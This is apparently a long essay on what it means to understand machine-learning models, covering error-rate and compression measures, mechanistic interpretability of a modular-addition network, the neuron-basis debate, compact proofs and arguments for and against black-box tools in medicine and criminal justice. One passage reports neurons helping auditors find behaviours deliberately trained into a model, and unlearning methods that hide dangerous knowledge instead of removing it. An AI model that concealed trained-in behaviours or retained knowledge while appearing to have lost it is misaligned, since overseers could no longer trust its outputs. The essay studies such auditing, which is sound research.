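*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) follows Muggleton and colleagues in defining comprehensibility by mistakes. For a given task, one model is more comprehensible than another if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random. This definition ranks models, but one could also rank people by counting the mistakes each makes with the same model.

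Researchers can measure error rates fairly easily, and any two error rates are comparable. But a ranking by error rate ignores everything else. Ana would tie with Cara, although Cara explains the model far better. The clerk who memorised all 252 decisions of the original loan rule would make no mistakes, so nobody could rank higher. If models were ranked this way too, a program that refused everyone would count as more comprehensible than the loan rule, since hardly anyone could apply it wrongly.

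Fürnkranz and colleagues recognise this problem and treat comprehensibility as only one aspect of interpretability. They call a model more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it as an explanation. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days is easy to apply but hard to justify. They collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people on learned rules in four domains. People showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones. The experiment measured plausibility, so it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes with longer rules.

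They also argue that these aspects come in order, so a model has to be comprehensible before it can be justifiable, and justifiable before it can be plausible. It is doubtful whether people's judgements follow this order. Xuan, Small and colleagues found that people were often confident about things the explanations didn't support, so a person could well find a model convincing because they had misread it.

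The ranking of models by how many mistakes people make with them also depends on who uses them. A statistician might make fewer mistakes with an equation than with a decision tree, while a nurse might make fewer with the tree. Neither model then ranks above the other unless someone decides whose mistakes to count or averages them over a particular group of people.

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, try to include more in their number. They distinguish four views of understanding: that it is a feeling, a compressed description, an ability to perform, or information organised within a person's wider knowledge. They find each view inadequate alone but persuasive in combination. Their measure therefore multiplies several factors:

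understanding = self-report × compression × integration × use × share of information

Self-report is 1 if the person says they understand and 0 if not. Compression compares the shortest possible description of what the person knows about the subject with the description the person actually has in mind. Integration is higher when more of this knowledge also helps the person think about other things. Use is how well the person performs on fair tests, which require both knowledge of the subject and background knowledge. The last factor is what share of all the information about the subject the person has. The result lies between 0 and 1. The effectiveness of an explanation is the person's understanding afterwards minus their understanding before, so it can be negative.

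Suppose an applicant says they understand the loan rule and scores 0.8 for compression and 0.5 for each of the other three factors (all values are invented). Their understanding is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The bank then sends a long list of past decisions, which the applicant memorizes. Their share of the information rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but their compression falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because they now store many separate facts instead of a pattern. If nothing else changes, their understanding falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the list's effectiveness as an explanation is −0.02.

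This measure is better than an error rate for judging the clerk, because a memorised table scores low on compression. But the choice to multiply also affects the ranking. If the bank multiplied the original scores on its two tests, Ben would get 0.40 and Ana 0.18, because one low score lowers a product sharply. An average with most of the weight on prediction ranked Ana above Ben.

The self-report is the weakest part of Cope and McBurney's formula. A person who knows the rule perfectly but denies understanding it out of modesty scores 0. Chromik and colleagues' participants rated their understanding lower after a test showed them how little they could predict. If such a test led a person to stop saying that they understood, their score would fall to 0, even though they had forgotten nothing and now judged their own knowledge more accurately.

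Nobody can calculate the measure either, as Cope and McBurney acknowledge. No general procedure can find the length of the shortest possible description, and their definition of a fair test relies on an ideal decision-maker that no computer can run. Calculating the measure would also require knowing how the person's mind stores what they know. The formula may still be useful as a list of things to look for. Of the two measures, only the error rate gives researchers a number they can use today, and it covers only one ability.

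### When three levels are a fair summary

A scale with shallow, medium and deep levels works when all the tests concern the same question, the people tested need the model for the same purpose, and nearly everyone who passes a harder test also passes the easier ones.

The scale for the loan rule breaks the first condition because its subject changes at the deeper levels. The three standards for understanding a refusal are better in this respect because they all concern the same refusal, and each adds something to the one before. An applicant who meets standard 2 for their own refusal may meet only standard 1 for somebody else's, so the bank should always report which refusal it asked about.

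The abilities people need depend on their purposes. In Speith and colleagues' hiring example, an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess what led to her own rejection. An auditor needs to assess the system's results as a whole and predict whether they will stay fair. A developer needs to be able to change an unfair system to correct it. A test that is "deep" for the applicant might therefore be routine for the auditor and useless to the developer.

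The bank can check whether its three tests form a single order by giving them all to the same people. Of the eight possible combinations of passes and failures, only four fit such an order: passing none, only the shallow test, the shallow and medium tests, or all three. A few exceptions may be careless mistakes, but if many people pass the deep test and fail the medium one, the levels don't form a single order.

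The three levels may form a single order for a small model but not for a larger one. With the original loan rule, anyone who can state how the program works can also calculate its decisions, so a person who passes the deep test will almost always pass the medium one. With 40 inputs, however, Ben can describe the parts well and still predict poorly.

The bank could give every employee a place in a single order by counting people as deep only if they had also passed the easier tests. But Ben would then rank as shallow, alongside people who can only repeat the reason given in a letter. The bank would do better to keep his two scores separate, because they show that he should help write the explanations and leave the predictions to Ana.

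## What deep understanding of a whole neural network would require

On the three-level scale used for the loan rule, a person with deep comprehension can say how a model's parts produce its behaviour, where it will fail, and how to rebuild it. This is easy for a one-line rule with an exception. But a network that recognises objects in photographs has millions of parameters, and a large language model has billions, so it is doubtful that anyone could understand a whole network this deeply.

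### A short recipe with a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand these lines. After training, researchers can read every weight (the parameter on a connection between units) and compute anything that happens inside the network. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

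Lillicrap and Kording argue that the code for training a network is compact but the trained network isn't. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to distil Go into books, without much success, because any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that do many things well to resemble Go, since most of what they learn comes from a world full of facts that don't follow from other facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. People know such facts about thousands of kinds of object, and a network with similar knowledge has to store them somewhere. When they wrote, nobody could readily compress a network for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 free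 parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without mentioning single atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarized this way, because gas atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole history. The units of a trained network also differ from one another. Lillicrap and Kording say a useful summary would let programmers write a strong Go program without training it. This is close to the part of the deep test in which people must rebuild the model.

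The argument gives strong reason to doubt that a short description could replace the network, but weaker reason to doubt that a person could understand it, because a person can understand how a system uses a mass of facts without knowing the facts. Suppose the bank's rule also added or subtracted points according to a table of 10,000 postcodes. Nobody could shorten the table or recite it, but anyone could see that the program looks up the postcode and adds the number beside it. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a similar division for the brain, between compact principles and data that nobody can compress. In a neural network, the same weights store the facts and do the computing, so researchers first have to tell the two apart.

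### Understanding the recipe is not understanding the learning

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people understand neural networks best through how the networks learn. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) shows that this understanding is also limited, because a person may know the rule that updates the weights and still not understand what happens when a computer applies it repeatedly. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

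Training is sensitive to its starting point. The weights begin at random values, and a small difference in those values can grow, just as a slight nudge decides which way a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof will roll. Training also involves feedback, because each update changes the weights that the next update depends on. How training proceeds depends on the data too, so the same procedure can behave differently with other examples.

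Engineers can't remove these properties without changing how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible. This is convincing for the exact path that the weights take, but less so for the broader patterns they also include under learning opacity. Meteorologists understand why winter is colder than summer, even though they can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Stein and Raidl's examples of broader patterns include grokking, in which a network that memorised its training examples long ago suddenly starts to get new ones right. Researchers have explained in some detail how this happens in at least one small network.

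### A network that adds on a dial

Neel Nanda and colleagues published the analysis in 2023, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer. It did addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

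The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a dial with 113 marks, each mark is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, from the next, so 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. A full turn is 113 marks, so going past the top of the dial subtracts 113 and leaves the remainder.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It works with their sines and cosines, in three steps:

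1. It converts each input number into the sine and cosine of its angle. Call the two angles A and B.
2. It combines them by the formulas taught in school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, to get the cosine and sine of the sum.
3. For every possible answer, with angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C). This equals 1 if C is the right answer and is smaller otherwise, so the network chooses the answer with the highest value.

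With one dial, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 37. The network therefore uses five dials, on which the numbers from 0 to 112 go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times instead of once. Different wrong answers score close to 1 on different dials. For example, 79 scores 0.998 on the dial with 35 turns but only 0.29 on the one with 14. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

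Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. The weights that encode the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, and the weights that produce the answers used the same frequencies. Between them were 512 neurons, simple units that each produce a number, called an activation, for a given input. For about 85 per cent of these neurons, waves of a single frequency approximated the activations well. When the researchers removed any one of the five key frequencies from the output, the predictions became much worse. When they removed everything except those five, the predictions improved slightly.

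They could then follow the procedure as it formed. The network first memorised its training examples. From about the 1,400th update to the 9,400th, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure but still did badly on new sums. Training also penalised large weights, and this penalty then removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only at this stage, although the network had been changing gradually up to then.

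*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that fairly small changes to the design of a network trained on the same task can lead it to use a different procedure. Some networks find the point halfway between the two positions on the dial instead of adding the two angles. The direction of this point from the centre is enough to work out the sum. But if the two positions are almost opposite each other, the midpoint lies near the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network has to rely on its other dials for that pair. Someone who only checks that a network gives the right sums cannot tell which procedure it uses.

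Nanda and colleagues had also shown that the neurons' activations fit the multiplication formulas, but they had not fully explained how such simple units multiply. Yip and colleagues explained this in 2024 for the networks that use midpoints. They found that each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the angle and midpoint procedures are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. So even for a network this small, it took years to find out which parts of the explanation were general.

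Someone who has learned all this deeply understands the whole network, because they can explain how it works and could write a program that does the same. But the researchers chose a task with a short exact rule, more like noughts and crosses than Go, so Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about large networks remain.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation of this kind. It must be:

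- model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the larger product around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool
- ontic, so that the things it mentions really exist in the network
- causal-mechanistic, with a step-by-step chain from input to output and no gaps
- falsifiable, so that it makes predictions that could turn out wrong

The account of modular addition meets all four requirements. The surrogate that penalises young applicants fails the second, because the bank's program contains nothing about age.

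Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's too. A table of all 252 of the bank's decisions is behaviourally faithful, but it has no step that counts missed payments.

They admit that all of this depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. Lillicrap and Kording doubt almost exactly this. Both views could be partly right if a language model combines some short general procedures with a great many facts.

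It is also unclear whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express the original network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. With different settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether this is a problem. Biologists study cells, organs or ecosystems depending on their purpose, without asking which level is the true one. If the same holds for networks, two people could both understand a network deeply while dividing it into different parts.

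### Choosing between explanations

Explanations can conflict, so researchers still need a way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. The paper collects virtues from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It identifies three as the most important for choosing between explanations.

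One is simplicity, which they measure in several ways, such as by the number of things an explanation mentions or by the length of its shortest description. Another is fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. The third comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the function

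hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation E gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this value. If someone changed one of the five frequencies in the account of modular addition, it would no longer fit the network. An account of the form "the network memorised these answers, with these exceptions" can absorb any surprise by adding another exception, but each one makes it more complex.

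They also value explanations that connect observations. Suppose someone claims that a coin has the same face on both sides, but doesn't know which face. Under this claim, each toss has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, the same as for an ordinary coin. But the probability of two heads in a row is 1/2, not 1/4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this connection co-explanation and measure it by the logarithm of the ratio of the last two probabilities, which here is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

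Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the usual methods fall short of these standards. Sparse autoencoders can list features that have little effect on what the model does, and researchers can add to the list without much justification. Circuits, which trace how parts of the model interact on one task, give better causal explanations, but researchers rarely connect the circuits for different tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a catalogue of a model's features to a catalogue of beetles made by a biologist who learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact.

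Lillicrap and Kording's argument is a reason to be careful with the preference for simplicity. If a network's behaviour depends on thousands of unrelated facts, the simplest available explanation will be simple because it omits most of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that accuracy and simplicity can conflict, and recommend looking for explanations in which neither can be improved without losing some of the other.

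### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Jason Gross and colleagues made this trade-off measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They reasoned that someone who understands a model can prove things about it with less work.

Suppose the bank wants to prove that its rule approves nobody with an income below 30,000. The clerk who has memorised the table can check all 72 relevant entries, which cover six incomes, six possible numbers of missed payments and two lengths of time in the job. Someone who understands the rule can argue that an income below 30,000 contributes less than 6 points, that missed payments only subtract points, and that the score is therefore below 6. This proof is much shorter, and it also covers incomes that aren't in the table, such as 27,350.

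Researchers can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, for instance that it gets at least 95 per cent of cases right. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding, and it becomes impossible when there are too many inputs. A proof based on an explanation of the network can skip most of the cases. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to allow for the worst the unexplained part could do, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

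Gross and colleagues used 102 proof strategies to establish lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Wu and colleagues applied the method to the kind of task on which the two teams had disagreed. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee, so the method offers a clearly better way to compare explanations than arguing about which sounds better.

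The method has not yet been made to work on large models. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers, and a proof has to assume the worst about each of them, so the errors accumulate from step to step. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still considered getting informative bounds for much larger networks an open problem.

Proof length also measures the explanation more directly than it measures a person's understanding, since a computer can run a short proof that nobody follows. The better test for people would be whether they can find such a proof or explain why it works. That test would distinguish the clerk from someone who understands the rule.

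### The dispute about single neurons

Researchers still disagree about which parts of a large language model to describe. Early studies found that many neurons, the obvious candidates, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known one, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If this is right, nobody can interpret the neurons until a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, has separated the concepts.

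In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. He now blames weak tools and the old image model's architecture. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

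Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many poles that seem to mix unrelated jobs turn out to have acquired them in related steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations, so they are rough at best.

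A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim more systematically. The researchers used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then gave the descriptions to a second AI as judge. The judge could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with the judge's simulation, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. This is the rebuilding test on a small scale, applied to one neuron at a time. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

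Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. One of their neurons adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds. Their figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent therefore measure different things, and neither exactly confirms the other.

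Other results also favour neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, a 2012 image network, directions that combine many neurons gave more complete and easier to understand explanations. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's design is old too. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. If so, a person could understand the neurons and still have trouble understanding what passes between them.

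### What readable parts give a person

Even if nearly every neuron is readable, there may be too many for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or part of a word) to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who spent ten seconds reading a description of each neuron would need almost 800 hours to cover those the largest model used for one token.

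This is a fair picture of what understanding the whole model would involve, but it is probably too pessimistic for someone with a narrow question. Someone asking why a model answered "Austin" can ignore neurons that only affect punctuation. Facts are also spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

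Readable parts already help with more limited tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. This worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model, and helped show that most methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. Someone who saw only the model's answers might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

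Of the abilities Speith and colleagues describe, readable neurons let a person recognise what a part stands for, intervene on it, and sometimes assess whether the model has a hidden fault. They help much less with explaining how thousands of parts work together, or with designing a model that would do the same. Someone who knew that one step in the bank's program counts missed payments and another checks time in the job would still have to learn that the second changes the effect of the first. In a large network, most of what a person would have to learn is how parts interact in this way. Replacing one neuron with a simulation that is 73 per cent right may do little harm, but the errors from replacing all of them could add up, much as they do in long proofs.

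### Understanding held by a team or by an AI

A team could divide up the 286,000 descriptions so that no one person has to read them all. Ana, who predicts the bank's larger model well, and Ben, who knows its parts, already divide their knowledge in a similar way. If their manager asks which applicants would lose their loans if the bank removed one component, neither can answer alone, but Ben can say what the component does and Ana can say which applicants that would affect. It seems reasonable to say that together they understand the model better than either does alone.

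It doesn't follow that any person understands it that well. For Strevens, understanding an explanation requires grasping how its statements fit together, and a large team may have no member who does. Each member may know one circuit and rely on what colleagues say about the rest. A team leader who knows how the circuits connect, but not what happens inside each one, is in a better position and understands the network at a coarser level, as an aircraft designer may understand an aeroplane without being able to design its engines. This understanding is less useful if a small irregularity in one circuit can change what another does, because the network's behaviour will then surprise the leader, who will have to go back to the specialists.

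Using an AI to do the analysis raises a harder problem, because the analysis may succeed without any person understanding the network. Lillicrap and Kording mention that humans might never be able to understand a trained network, but that some future superhuman AI could. AI already does part of this work. In Tigges and colleagues' tests, one AI wrote the descriptions and another used them, and the descriptions passed without any person having to understand the neurons.

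Suppose such an AI tells an engineer that a lending network refuses certain applicants because one of its circuits treats a gap in employment as a missed payment. If the AI is reliable, the engineer now knows why the network refuses them. But an engineer who can't say what would happen to an applicant with a gap and a perfect record doesn't yet understand the reason, like the boy who heard about the faulty wiring. The engineer can ask the AI, but Speith and colleagues would not count reading out its answer as explaining.

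The engineer's reason for believing the AI also matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model whose workings nobody knows to an oracle, which people can trust only for outside reasons such as its track record. An engineer who trusts the second AI because it has usually been right is treating it as an oracle too. A proof that a computer can check would be a better reason for trust, but even then the engineer might know that the network is accurate without knowing how it works.

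A person can still learn from an AI. Chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero and could then use them without the machine. The engineer could be tested in the same way. After the AI explains the circuit and is switched off, the engineer has to predict what the network will do with new applicants, choose a change that would correct the fault, and say which other decisions the change would affect. An engineer who can do this understands that part of the network, even if the AI found the explanation.

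## When a person needs a working tool and when they need to understand it

People use many tools they don't understand, usually without harm. A traveller can read a menu with a translation program while knowing nothing about neural networks. Defenders of black-box tools think the same can be true of serious decisions, as long as there is good evidence that the tool is reliable. If they are right, some people don't need the understanding that explanations are meant to provide.

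### The argument from medicine

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing for certain how it works. In both cases they had evidence that the drug helped. Defenders of black-box medical AI argue that doctors can trust a well-tested model on the same grounds.

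Plausible medical theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning, more patients will get a wrong diagnosis, and the reasoning may be wrong too.

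On this view, even the pneumonia model's lower risks for patients with asthma were correct, because these patients really were less likely to die under their usual care. But it would have been wrong to use the model to decide who needed that care. The proposed remedy is to approve each model for a specific task, as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions, and to test it on that task. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice that predicting who will die under usual care is a different task from deciding who needs that care, and finding the asthma pattern in the model made this difference obvious.

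The comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because human bodies are much the same from one hospital to the next, but records and images depend on local equipment and habits. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. This could easily have raised the network's score on a test at the same hospital. Tests at several hospitals, which defenders of black-box tools also recommend, would have been more likely to expose the problem.

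A patient's diagnosis also depends on how well the doctor and the model work together. Suppose one model is right about 95 patients in 100, and the doctor can't tell which five it gets wrong. A simpler model is right about only 92, but the doctor can see how it reaches its answers and so catches four of its eight errors. If the doctor never overrules a correct answer, the simpler model leads to 96 correct diagnoses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. This has to be tested in each case, because explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it stops people from making sure a model works for new patients, or from combining its output well with a clinician's judgement.

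### Reliability as a reason for trust

Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an expert bird-watcher who recognises a rare bird at a glance. The expert knows what the bird is but can't say exactly how they recognised it, while a novice who guesses correctly doesn't know what it is.

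*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this idea to computer simulations and names four sources of reliability: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it tends to give true outputs, which requires more than having been right so far. People can judge this tendency from the algorithm's technical performance, how well it incorporates relevant scientific knowledge, and other people's scrutiny, such as attempts to replicate its results.

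Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos, reported a score of 0.954, and checked that the network hadn't just memorised the photos. Durán argues that the network is not reliable, because societies decide what counts as a crime and no accepted body of science connects crime with the shape of a face.

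The score is the area under a curve, which gives the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen person from the criminal group above one from the other group. Durán misreads it as meaning that the network classified about 95 per cent of the photos correctly. Even a network that classified 95 per cent of each group correctly would do badly outside the study, because convictions are rarer there than in the study, where about two fifths of the photos showed people from the criminal group. In a town of 10,000 where 100 people have a conviction, it would flag 95 of them and 495 others, so about five out of six people it flagged would be innocent.

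Durán also uses the example to argue that transparency doesn't help, since looking inside the network only shows how it produced its classifications. This argument is less convincing, because the network could use the curvature of the mouth, and anyone who learned that it relied on this trait would ask whether it had learned to detect smiles. Durán accepts in a footnote that a defender of explanations could argue this way.

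A tool can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. This works well where there is no oil, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so they land in it and get stuck. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

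Durán's theory therefore still requires some understanding. A patient may not need to understand the model, but experts have to understand the task well enough to judge whether the model is likely to keep succeeding, and sometimes they may have to look inside the model to find out.

Smart and colleagues accept reliability as a reason to believe a model's output, but they don't think it is enough to justify acting on that output when the decision has serious consequences for someone. A prisoner with a high risk score from COMPAS, for example, can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest such decisions and hold somebody accountable for them, and that this requires human procedures around the model.

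A judge who hears the prisoner and can overrule the score might provide this without knowing how COMPAS works internally. But the judge has to know what the score already takes into account. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and judges are supposed to factor this in themselves, but many of them may not know that.

### Simple models where the stakes are high

Rudin's own solution is to use a model that the judge can read. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learned model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are

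- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can see immediately that it ignores the current offence. A defendant can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and can argue that this is unfair.

Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 items is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. On a form with three items, it is about 3 per cent.

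Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something to people. When she helped to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, because this led them to correct errors in the data. She has yet to find a high-stakes problem that requires a black box, though she allows that there may be one.

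She suggests two possible laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It seems easier to enforce, because the organisation that wants the black box has to do the comparison.

Rudin's case is strong for bail, parole and loans, but it applies less well to tasks such as recognising images, where she acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains. She thinks developers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but such models would still be much harder to understand than a list of three short rules.

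### What the explanation is for

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem". People usually want a model to be interpretable for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that goal. For example, a bank can test whether its program discriminates by sex without explaining any of the program's decisions, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the results.

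Krishnan also argues that explaining what caused an output doesn't justify it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, quotes a comparison to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons were firing. But Krishnan doesn't go as far as saying that people should abandon the concept of interpretability.

Speith and colleagues reply that it is premature to look only at the final goals. Different goals often require the same abilities, so these abilities are worth studying in their own right. They add that engineers might make a system fair by technical means, but people may still need an explanation to tell that it is fair. Some goals, such as oversight, also include understanding, since nobody can oversee a system without understanding something about it.

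In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. They argue that a justification needs only normative reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The bank could justify refusing the established applicant by showing that people with that income and payment record often default, regardless of how its program reached the decision.

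This may be enough for an applicant who wants to know whether the refusal was reasonable, but one who suspects discrimination needs to know what actually led to the decision. An employer can find a respectable reason for rejecting almost anyone, including a person it rejected because of her sex.

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge sorts out these cases with a distinction borrowed from the biologist Ernst Mayr. The proximate cause of a warbler flying south on a particular day is the arrival of a cold air mass, while an ultimate cause is the lack of food in winter. Similarly, the proximate aim of explaining a model may always be to help someone understand it, while the ultimate aim depends on where people use the model. In medical practice, the ultimate aim is to save lives, or to use the most reliable methods with the patient's consent. In law,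 it is to establish who is responsible. In science, it is to understand the phenomenon the model is about.

When people want to understand a model only as a means to another goal, something else may serve that goal better. A hospital that wants to save lives may do more good with another clinical trial than with an explanation. A court that wants to hold a manager responsible for a hiring decision has fewer substitutes for an explanation. Boge cites Baum and colleagues, who argue that a manager who had a suitable explanation of the system's recommendation could bear direct responsibility for following it.

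### When evidence of reliability is enough

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a person can reasonably use a black-box tool on evidence of reliability alone if:

1. people can find out whether its outputs were right, including its negative ones
2. they have tested it on the same kind of case and for the same purpose, and repeat the tests as conditions change
3. a single error does little harm, or somebody is likely to catch it in time
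4. the person only has to use the output, and doesn't have to contest it, justify it to someone else or change the tool
5. where the stakes are high, no readable model does the job about equally well

The first condition is easy to overlook. The bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its program could wrongly refuse every recent starter with a missed payment and still have an excellent record on the loans it approved.

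### The hurricane forecaster

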